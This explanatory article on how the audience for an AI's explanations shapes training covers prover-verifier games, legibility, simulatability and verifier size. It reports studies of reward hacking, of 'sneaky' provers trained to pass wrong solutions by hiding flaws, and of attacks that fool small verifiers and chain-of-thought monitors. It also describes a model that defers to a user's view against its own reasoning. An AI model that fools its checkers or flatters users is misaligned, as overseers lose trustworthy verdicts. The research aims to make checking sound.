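# Choosing the audience an AI's explanations must satisfy

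## Why an explanation needs a named audience

AI systems that answer hard questions usually give reasons for their answers, such as the steps of a calculation or the argument for a diagnosis. Developers often judge the quality of those reasons by how a person, another AI model, or a program that checks formal proofs responds to them. This responder is the explanation's *audience*, and the AI that writes the explanation is the *author model*. Developers can also train the author model on the audience's responses. The choice of audience then affects what the model learns to write and which of its errors go undetected.

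Two odd numbers always add up to an even number. A mathematician needs only one line to see why: odd numbers are congruent to 1 modulo 2, and 1 + 1 ≡ 0 (mod 2). That line explains nothing to a twelve-year-old who has never learned modular arithmetic, but the child can follow an explanation with counters. If you pair up an odd number of counters, one is left over. The same happens with a second odd number. The two leftover counters form a pair, so every counter has a partner and the total is even.

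Both versions express the same idea, since the single counter is the 1 in the congruence. But the mathematician might object that the fact also holds for negative odd numbers, and nobody can lay out −3 counters. We can't say which version is clearer until we say for whom. Researchers in mathematics education have built the audience into their definition of proof. Knox, who studies how young pupils argue about odd and even numbers, uses a definition by Stylianides that requires a proof to satisfy two audiences. It must be within reach of the classroom community and use reasoning that the wider mathematical community could endorse.

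A much larger case arose in professional mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Within a day, several independently written checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide for human readers that reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Number theorists therefore had only the beginnings of an explanation, although the explanation was complete for the checkers. William Thurston's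 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* had argued decades earlier that mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true.

### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the audience belongs in the definition of explanation. Carl Hempel, who set the terms of the modern debate, treated an explanation as an argument that derives the event from general laws and particular conditions. He agreed that listeners differ in what they can understand, but thought a theory of explanation could leave this aside. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, instead defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different questions. Someone who asks why a conductor is warped may want to know why this one warped and its neighbour did not, or why it is warped today when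 it was straight last week, and an answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

Peter Achinstein argued that to explain is to try to help another person understand by answering that person's question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* illustrates this with a power cut. A householder who asks why the lights have gone out wants them back on, so a correct answer drawn from Maxwell's equations does not help.

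Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen's account that if the context can settle what counts as a relevant answer, then anything can explain anything. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts, a believer in "astral influence" explains the time of a person's death by the position of the stars. A defender of van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules such answers out. That seems right, but it brings in a standard from outside the conversation, since an audience of astrologers would accept the explanation. An audience can settle whether it understands an AI's explanation, but it can't make the explanation true.

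The idea entered AI research through work on "explainable AI", which tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) surveyed some 400 contributions to that field and found no agreed definition. They started from a dictionary entry for "explanation" and noticed that the audience determines both which details are worth giving and whether those details have made anything clear. Their definition therefore opens with "Given an audience" and calls an AI explainable if it produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

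That definition concerns how a model works inside. But a person who wants to rely on a model's solution often needs a way to tell whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, separates the two by using *legibility* to mean how well a reader can follow a solution and spot its errors, whatever went on inside the model that wrote it. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer. A legible explanation can be unfaithful, since a model could reach an answer by a lucky shortcut and then write out a derivation that it never used.

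Naming the reader in the prompt has limited effect. *ELI-Why* (2025), a benchmark of explanations for readers with different educational backgrounds, found in user studies that GPT-4 struggled to match the intended level, especially for advanced learners. In automated tests on several model families, explanations for different grades fell within a similar, narrow range of complexity. Those models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, training can use the audience's actual responses, while an instruction only describes the audience.

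### How a response becomes training

The training runs in a loop.

1. The author model receives a problem and writes an explanation. Often this is its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, also called its reasoning trace.
2. The audience reads the text and responds. It may accept or reject the solution, give it a score, or do something more demanding, such as carrying on from the middle.
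3. A program turns the response into a number, the reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the author model so that texts with a higher reward become more likely and texts with a lower reward become less likely.

Over many thousands of repetitions, the model's writing shifts towards whatever the audience rewards. Truth matters only as far as it affects the audience's response, unless the developers also check the explanations against *ground truth*, a correct answer they know independently of the audience's verdict.

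Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not make its explanations readable either. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only when a grading program found that its final answer matched the known one. The program was in effect the audience, and it checked only the answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and worked each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, reliably told right from wrong in the model's early work but were slower and less accurate on its later work.

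### When reward rises and reliability falls

An audience can make the mistake of rejecting a correct explanation or accepting an incorrect one. Terms for avoiding these errors come from computer scientists' study of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Completeness* means that the audience accepts correct explanations, and *soundness* means that it rejects incorrect ones, including those written to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues combine the two in a formal definition of "checkability". Neither people nor AI models achieve either perfectly, so in practice one measures error rates, such as the *false acceptance rate*, which is the share of incorrect explanations that the audience accepts.

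Suppose 80% of an author model's explanations are correct, and its audience accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, the audience accepts 760 of the 800 correct ones and 20 of the 200 incorrect ones. It accepts 780 in total, or 78%, and 97.4% of those are correct, so its verdict is fairly safe to rely on.

Suppose each acceptance earns a reward of 1 and each rejection 0, so that the average reward equals the acceptance rate. Training can raise that rate by making the author right more often or by making its wrong explanations more convincing. If it does the latter and false acceptance climbs to 60%, the audience now accepts 120 of the 200 incorrect explanations. Acceptance, and therefore reward, rises to 88%, but the correct share of accepted explanations falls to 86.4%. The last column below shows an author that earned the same reward by raising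 its accuracy to about 91.8%, with the audience unchanged.

| Per 1,000 explanations | Before training | Wrong answers more convincing | Author more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 760 | 760 | 872 |
| Incorrect and accepted | 20 | 120 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate (average reward) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Correct share of accepted explanations | 97.4% | 86.4% | 99.1% |

A developer who watches only the reward sees the same ten-point gain in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs ground truth for at least a sample of the explanations.

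The author's incentive to be correct also weakens. At the start, a correct explanation was 85 percentage points more likely to pass than an incorrect one. After soundness fell, the gap was 35 points. If it reached zero, the audience's response would give the author no reason to be correct.

*Reward hacking* is raising the reward by exploiting errors in how a training scheme assigns it, instead of doing the task better. It doesn't require anything like a plan to deceive. If a confident tone or a skipped step happens to get wrong answers past the audience, those texts get more reward and the model produces more of them. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately provoked an extreme case by rewarding a model only for the score a small verifier gave it. They counted the attack as a success once fewer than 20% of the model's solutions were correct. Verifiers a thousandth the size of the model writing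 the solutions remained vulnerable until round four of their training.

This is why the definition of soundness has to include explanations written to fool the audience. The 10% in the example describes the mistakes the author made before anyone trained it against this audience. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies human checkers who can err, distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance whatever the prover does from guarantees that only limit the average error over some range of tasks. Training pushes the author to find the audience's weak spots, so an average over its ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how often it will fool the audience after training.

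### The audiences and the settings

Developers have five main kinds of audience to choose from:

- A weaker model is cheap enough to read every explanation in a training run, and it is less able than the author, as human readers of advanced systems may be.
- A model of equal ability can follow more of what the author writes, though it may share the author's blind spots.
- A lay person is often the one who must finally act on the explanation, with little knowledge of the subject and little time.
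- An expert can catch errors that a lay person would miss, but experts' hours are scarce and expensive.
- A proof-checking program accepts only arguments in a formal language whose every step follows by rule, and it takes no account of whether a human being could read them.

The audience used in training can differ from the audience the explanations are meant for. Kirchner and colleagues trained against small models in the hope of helping people, so the small models were a *stand-in audience*. How well a stand-in works may depend on the *ability gap*, the difference in capability between the stand-in and the AI writing the explanations.

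In a prover-verifier game, the audience is a verifier that learns to tell an author model's honest solutions from its deliberately wrong ones. In a debate, the audience is a judge that decides between two models arguing for different answers. Legibility training is the broader practice of rewarding a model for text that a chosen audience can follow and check. It can reduce accuracy, a loss called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form.

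In monitoring, a person or a model reads an author's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. At first, developers may not have trained the author to write for the monitor. Once they reward the author for the monitor's approval, the monitor becomes an audience like the others, and its false acceptance rate can rise in the same way.

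## Deciding what the audience has to do with the explanation

Once developers have an audience, they have to give it a task. A small model could grade a solution, for example, or finish it from the halfway point, and a text that does well at one of these jobs may do badly at the other. Most of the tests that researchers use fall under five headings:

- Following: the reader reports that the explanation makes sense, or shows it by answering questions about what the text says.
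- Checking: the reader labels the answer right or wrong.
- Continuing: the reader sees only the first part of the text and finishes the solution.
- Reproducing: the reader uses the explanation to reach the author model's answer or, in a harder version, learns from a set of explanations and then solves new cases without them.
- Predicting: the reader forecasts what the author model will do when the input changes.

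A small mistake in arithmetic can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a shop raises the price of an £80 jacket by 25% and later cuts the new price by 20%. The jacket ends up at £80 again, because the price rises to £100 and a fifth of £100 is £20. An author model writes this instead:

1. The jacket starts at £80.
2. The price goes up by 25% and then down by 20%.
3. The overall change is 25 − 20 = 5, so the price ends 5% higher.
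4. 5% of £80 is £4.
5. The jacket now costs £84.

The error is in line 3. The two percentages apply to different prices, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Lines 4 and 5 follow correctly from line 3.

### Following and checking

The jacket solution does well on a test of whether readers can follow it, because it is short, its steps are in order, and readers can say afterwards where the £4 came from. The test doesn't require them to check whether line 3 is true.

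Training on this kind of response favours familiar wording and a confident tone. The simplest way to game it is with fluent filler, such as "we now carefully combine both changes", which is easy to follow because it claims almost nothing. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether another model could recover the answer from the explanation alone. So an explanation may rate well because it states its conclusion, even if it does little to support it.

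In a checking test, the reader must give a verdict, which the developer can compare with ground truth. A checker who works through the two price changes gets £100 and then £80, and rejects the solution. A hurried checker might only confirm that 25 − 20 is 5 and that 5% of 80 is 4, and accept the solution because the arithmetic is right.

Training a model to satisfy checkers favours small, explicit steps, since these help correct solutions pass. The easiest way to get a wrong solution accepted is to hide the flaw where the checker doesn't look. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that a verifier accepted. As training went on, GPT-4 judged more of the individual steps in these solutions correct, and people became worse at spotting that the solutions were wrong.

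### Continuing

In a continuation test, the developer cuts one model's explanation short and has a second model finish it. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) used this test as a training reward in *Beyond Correctness*. They cut the first model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the opening to a smaller model that was not being trained. The first model received a reward of 1 if the smaller model reached the correct answer and 0 if it did not, plus a much smaller reward for its own final answer.

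If the five lines about the jacket were equally long, line 3 would end 60% of the way through. Half of the random cuts would come earlier, giving the partner a mostly correct start from which it could well reach £80. After a later cut, the partner would start with the claim that the price ends 5% higher. It might carry on to £84, and the author would lose its reward, or it might correct the mistake and the author would keep it. A single continuation is therefore an unreliable way to find an error. Over many cuts, though, an author that makes such mistakes should earn less reward than one that doesn't, unless the partner is good enough to correct them all.

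The reward favours reasoning that produces usable intermediate results early. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the trained model averaged 77.0% accuracy, against 76.2% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. When Lee and colleagues took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the gain was larger, with 84.2% against 82.2%.

The easiest way for a model to cheat is to state the answer in the opening lines, so that the partner only has to copy it. Lee and colleagues found that their model kept a larger lead when the partner saw just the first 10% to 30% of the text, and they took this as a sign that its openings were more informative. But a model that had learned to state its answer early would produce the same pattern. One would want to search those openings for the final answer before crediting the reasoning.

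### Reproducing an answer and teaching a method

In the simple version of the reproducing test, a reader works out an answer from the question and the explanation. If the developer checks whether that answer matches the author's, the jacket solution passes, because anyone who accepts its reasoning arrives at £84. Checking against the correct answer would catch the mistake.

Stating the answer is an even easier way to cheat here, since the reader sees the whole text. Hase and colleagues designed a score to correct for this. They had one model guess another model's output from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone was enough to guess the output, they classed it as leaking the answer. They then measured how much adding the explanation to the question improved the guesses, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two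 results.

Correcting for leakage can reverse the verdict on a system's explanations. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader could name one system's output from its explanations 93.7% of the time. The system's corrected score was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the reader. Leakage isn't a fault in itself. Human explanations leaked the answer in about 85% of cases in one dataset and 97% in another, as one would expect when an argument ends with its conclusion.

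Hase and colleagues also tried this as a training signal. With *x* for the question, *e* for the explanation and *ŷ* for the author's output, the reward was

α · p(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) − (1 − α) · p(*ŷ* | *e*),

where each p is the probability that the reader gives to the author's output, and α sets the balance between being helpful and not leaking. The gains were weak. With the steadier of their two training methods, only one of four changes in the corrected score was statistically significant.

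A developer can also take the explanation away before the test. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, valued explanations by how well they teach. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from a set of examples, with or without the teacher's explanations. It then faces new examples with no explanations at all. The value of the explanations is the difference

A(student taught with explanations) − A(student taught without them),

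where A is the share of new cases on which student and teacher agree. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. A note with each decision saying "we received far too many applications" would not help anyone predict the next one.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether an explanation could succeed just by giving away the answer. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and an explanation was a set of highlighted words. One fake method highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the next tenth of a negative one, which encodes the answer perfectly without explaining it. In one comparison with 1,000 training examples, students agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations and 82.8% of the time with the fake ones. Highlights based on the teacher's own attention weights, which reflect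 how much it relied on each word, raised agreement to 93.9%. An "explanation" that passed on all the teacher's internal parameters would still produce a perfect copy, so the researchers allowed only forms that people can read and used students built differently from the teacher.

Teaching favours methods that carry over to new cases, and a lesson built on the jacket solution passes on its error too. The student learns to subtract percentages. It answers £200 for a £200 coat that goes up by 10% and then down by 10%, when the true price is £198. A developer who marks the student against ground truth will find the mistake. Pruthi and colleagues mark the student against the teacher, so if the teacher really does subtract percentages, the two agree and the lesson scores well. That is the right result for understanding the teacher, but not for learning arithmetic.

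### Predicting what the author model will do

The predicting test comes from research on interpretable, or explainable, AI. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change to make the model give a different one. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that people can predict its behaviour.

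Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the counterfactual task easier to run by showing people an edited input and having them predict the output. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations and counted only the improvement. They used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, because otherwise a person could score well just by solving the problem. With 32 students and five explanation methods, they found few clear gains. The largest, about 11 points, came from LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and it appeared only on data in tables. Recent studies of language models, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also compare predictions with and without the explanation.

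Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations in ordinary language and called the property *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues defined two measures:

- Precision is the share of changed questions on which the model answers as the reader expected, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer.
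- Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when the explanation covers a more varied set.

For open-ended tasks such as summarising, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a reader's prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected.

GPT-4's precision was between 81% and 84% on yes-or-no questions that required several facts, with no clear difference between explaining before and after answering. GPT-4 is old, but the result about what people like is more lasting. Across explanations of the same answer, precision and human ratings of plausibility correlated at about 0.01, while the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.39. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings indicated which explanations would help them predict the model's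 behavior. A developer who trains for approval, which tests whether people can follow an explanation, has little reason to expect that people will predict the model better.

In the jacket example, a reader of line 3 would expect the author to say that an £80 price is still £80 after a 50% rise and a 50% cut. The correct answer is £60. If the author says £80, the explanation passes despite the mistake, because it describes what the model does. If the author says £60, the explanation fails, and the reader learns that the model doesn't generally use the rule in line 3.

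Training on predictions favours stable rules that a reader can apply to new inputs, but the easiest way to cheat is to give an oversimplified explanation that happens to fit most of the test cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 explained another model's verdicts on moral questions to which users had added their own opinions. The opinion had changed the verdict in half of the cases, but Opus blamed it every time, so it was right half the time. If the opinion had changed the verdict in 90% of cases, the same explanation would have been right 90% of the time.

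In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. One model answered the questions, and a second read its reasoning and predicted what it would have answered without the cue. Their measure multiplies the share of influenced answers that the second model detects by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, then takes the square root, so blaming the cue every time scores zero. Training then pushed the first model towards reasoning that made these predictions succeed.

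The measure rose by 31 to 48 points on planted cues across four datasets. On one of them, the reader detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The measure rose by only about 2 points on more general changes to the questions. On two of the four datasets, a reader who never saw the reasoning improved as well, so even these gains came from the author's answers becoming easier to predict. A model can evidently raise its score on a prediction test by changing its behaviour without improving its explanations.

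The reader's ability matters too. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own odd behaviour, using reports of experiments that had tested its causes. They then asked five other models of varying strength to use the explanations to predict the effect of changes to the prompt. The explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest, who had already been predicting well from the conversation alone. The explanations sounded confident and specific but were often wrong. A developer who tested only with a weak reader would have concluded that the training worked.

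### Justifying an answer and reporting its cause

A person can check an answer without learning how the model reached it. Karvonen and colleagues found a clear example of this when Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, explained some animation code. The code's randomNum(max, min) function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, typically after tracing each step correctly.

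A careful checker would reject that answer because the steps contradict the summary. But the text doesn't show why Gemma went wrong. The researchers found the cause by renaming the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", after which the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had suggested a range, and the model had relied on them instead of its own arithmetic.

An explanation can also be an informative report of what caused an answer but a terrible justification for it. One of Hase and Potts's test questions was whether it is wrong to eat a doughnut that your husband was saving, and the user added that they thought it wasn't. After training, the model reasoned that eating it was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and did so. The training had made the model admit to deferring to the user but had not stopped it from deferring.

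A legible solution is enough for someone who only needs to know whether this answer is right. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next question needs a predicting test, or a teaching test marked against the model's own answers. If the solution had shown the jacket's price rising to £100 and falling back to £80, any competent checker would accept it, even from a model that had memorised the answer. The checker would have to change the numbers in the problem to find out whether it had.

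## Setting the size of the checker in a prover-verifier game

A developer who wants a model to run the chosen checking test still has to decide how capable that model should be. If the checker is too weak, it can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones, and its verdicts are useless for training the author model. If it is as capable as the author, it may accept solutions that no person could follow. Most of the evidence comes from prover-verifier games, in which developers train the checker along with the author, using the tricks that fooled the checker in one round as its training examples in the next.

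*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier scores well when it answers correctly. The author model, which this literature calls the prover, sends the verifier a message and scores well whenever the verifier answers "yes", right or wrong. Both gain from a clear message when "yes" is right, but when "yes" is wrong, the author model gains only if the verifier errs, so the verifier has to learn to rely only on what it can confirm for itself.

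In one experiment, each picture was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing a small plus sign, and the correct answer was "yes" if the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could process only part of the grid and relied on the prover's message for where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it was the right colour. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that most resembled such a plus, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

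If the author's messages look different when its claim is false, a verifier can become accurate by learning to spot that difference, without checking anything. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and went on optimising the author against it, then optimised the messages directly. The verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained author and 0.99 against the optimised messages. Another verifier, trained with an author that always cooperated, scored 0 under both attacks.

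### Why the verifier moves first

To move, in this game, is to commit to a strategy, which for a neural network means a set of weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the verifier could move, the author could move and the question could appear. Most of them go wrong:

- If the verifier sees the question before it moves, its best strategy is a fixed answer to that one question, and it never learns to check.
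- If the author moves first, the verifier will exploit whatever the author's messages reveal about the truth. The author does best to send messages that reveal nothing.
- If both move together, a good way of checking is stable once they have found it. But it is also stable for the verifier to ignore every message, because neither side can improve matters alone.

When the verifier moves first and the question comes later, every equilibrium is a reliable way of checking answers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, meaning that the verifier picks the strategy that does best once the prover has made its best reply. The verifier is like an exam board that publishes its marking scheme in advance. Candidates will use any loophole, so the board needs a scheme that only right answers can satisfy.

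In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes-or-no questions to school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family that are now several generations old. A single model plays the author in either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on the prompt. It should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Let π(*x*) be the author's solution to problem *x*. Let c(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* has the correct final answer and 0 if not, and let v(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The helpful author is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold.

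- Completeness: for every *x*, c(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and v(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every *x* and every author π′ in the same model family, if c(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then v(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Completeness here requires the author to solve every problem and the verifier to accept the correct explanations. Soundness covers only authors of the same size and architecture, trained in the same way. This limit is sensible because these are the models whose answers the verifier will check, but a developer who upgrades the author has to establish soundness again.

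### What the theorem leaves open

In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues state that the two conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium with the verifier leading. The theorem assumes that a solution that suits its author's role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that suit the role, those with higher verifier scores earn more.

The theorem gives a reason to think that the incentives are right, but it doesn't guarantee how a trained network will behave. It assumes that the author could be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas a language model writes with some randomness and can represent only some mappings. Training may also fail to find the equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local one. Anil and colleagues had already warned that systems deployed before reaching equilibrium might behave unexpectedly.

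The proof also assumes that the verifier's error is zero at equilibrium, and this assumption matters more for choosing the verifier's size. It requires a verifier that could classify every solution correctly, which a deliberately small model may be unable to do. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found another weakness in the theory. They proved that if one relaxes the restrictions Anil and colleagues placed on each side's strategies, an equilibrium of the original one-message game need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. Their version lets the verifier query the prover over several rounds and replaces average error with worst-case error. The change of measure matters because a verifier that always fails on one problem in a thousand has an average error of 0.1% and a worst-case error of 100%.

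Hammond and Adam-Day also tried the games on code, with GPT-4o as author and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The verifier had to determine whether a program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The question-and-answer version raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. They also counted the programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts. Most versions of the game reduced that number, but none controlled the worst case as the theory describes.

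To guarantee results against every possible author, a check needs odds of catching an error that don't depend on what the author writes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference schedule that has to meet a list of requirements. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, an organiser who picks one at random and checks it against fixed records has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding the conflict, however persuasive the author is. A small neural verifier has no such guaranteed minimum, so developers have to test it by attacking it.

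### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a set of grade-school word problems, then split the combined set in half so that the author and verifier never trained on the same problem.

1. They gathered solutions from the original author and from the authors of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem.
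3. They froze the verifier and gave the author problems with a randomly chosen role, helpful or sneaky.
4. A program compared each final answer with ground truth, the verifier scored the solution, and reinforcement learning adjusted the author.
5. They stopped when the sneaky author's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful author's correct ones, and added the new solutions to the pool for the next verifier.

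Both models restarted from their original weights each round. Only the pool of solutions carried over, so any gain in the verifier's robustness came from training on more of the author's tricks.

The "signed relative convincingness" reward worked best. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. V′ is a solution's verifier score minus the batch's average score. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a solution that suits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

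| Normalised score V′ | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Correct | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Zero or below | Either | −1 | −1 |

A helpful author gets −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution and −0.8 for a convincing wrong one. This breaks the theorem's requirement that a solution suited to the role always gets a higher reward than one that isn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that meets the requirement, which gave the verifier's score to solutions that suit the role and −2 to all others, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could use style as a "tell" for the role instead of checking the mathematics. A tiny classifier could still separate the two roles' solutions late in training under this reward, but it did little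 better than guessing by the last round of the signed reward.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds one and three. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The round-one sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. The round-three solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader can catch the round-one mistake by checking the arithmetic, but every multiplication in the round-three solution is right, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

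### What the verifier's size changed

Kirchner and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in pretraining, relative to the author's.

| Verifier's compute relative to the author's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced a weak author with illegible solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful author improved over the rounds, and the sneaky author took longer to fool the verifier |
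| Equal | The author was accurate but its solutions were illegible, and the verifier did not become more robust |

When the verifier was 1/10,000 the size of the author, the failure was obvious. Given the problem about Shawna's father, the author wrote paragraph after paragraph announcing that it would introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then concluded that the father had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check a solution. When the two models are the same size, they suspect that the sneaky author could more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, an example of the correlated errors that similar models tend to make.

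Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish either. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings could have caused the failures at either end. The main setting they tuned was how much of the verifier's training data came from each earlier round. They tuned it with a verifier at 1/1,000 and reused the value at the other sizes, so the comparison favours the middle of the range. They also report no sizes between 1/60 and 1 for the main game, so a larger verifier could stop helping anywhere in that gap.

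Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues took verifiers from five rounds and trained new authors only to attack them. One attacker used the signed reward, one used the stricter reward with the −2 penalty, and one earned only the verifier's score. An attacker using either of the first two rewards counted as successful once 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful author's correct solutions. Against verifiers at 1/100, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. At 1/1,000, the signed-reward and score-only attackers both kept finding exploits until round four.

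These results measure how much training it takes to fool a verifier. A resistant verifier may still have weak spots. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete", and an attacker with more steps or access to the verifier's weights might have done better.

A developer shouldn't carry these ratios over to other tasks without testing them, because a verifier's accuracy depends on the problem as well as on the model that wrote the solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers on twelve benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with no adversarial training. Verifiers recognised correct solutions more often when the problems were easy. Wrong solutions were harder to catch when they came from stronger models. More capable verifiers did steadily better on problems of medium difficulty. On easy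 problems greater capability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a threshold. When a strong model had written the solutions, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifier sometimes gained almost nothing.

Kirchner and colleagues used problems that were easy by the standards of 2024 and are even easier by today's. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute could plausibly follow a few lines of school arithmetic, but it might be hopeless at checking a research-level proof by the same prover. The game would then fail at 1/1,000, as it did at 1/10,000 with the easier problems.

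A result by Hammond and Adam-Day suggests a better way to set the size than using a ratio of compute. They trained verifiers of different sizes to judge whether two graphs, or networks of points and links, had the same structure. An informative author helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to solve it by questioning the author. A smaller verifier couldn't use the help, and a larger one needed it less. This was a toy task with graphs of about ten points, but a developer can test on a new task whether a verifier can solve it alone and whether it can learn to solve it by questioning the author, before committing to that verifier.

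### Whether people could check the solutions

The small verifier stood in for people. Kirchner and colleagues' main human test used solutions from the game with the verifier at 1/1,000, so there is no comparable human evidence for the rest of the range that worked. The test included solutions from the starting model, from the helpful author after each round, and from a model rewarded only for correct answers. The 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper, and made 15,983 judgements. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance. They also left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions, so the test provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

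People judged the helpful author's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, it solved many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were about as legible. That is a high standard, because the starting model had learned from human-written derivations, but the game did not raise legibility above it. Training for correctness alone made solutions less legible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

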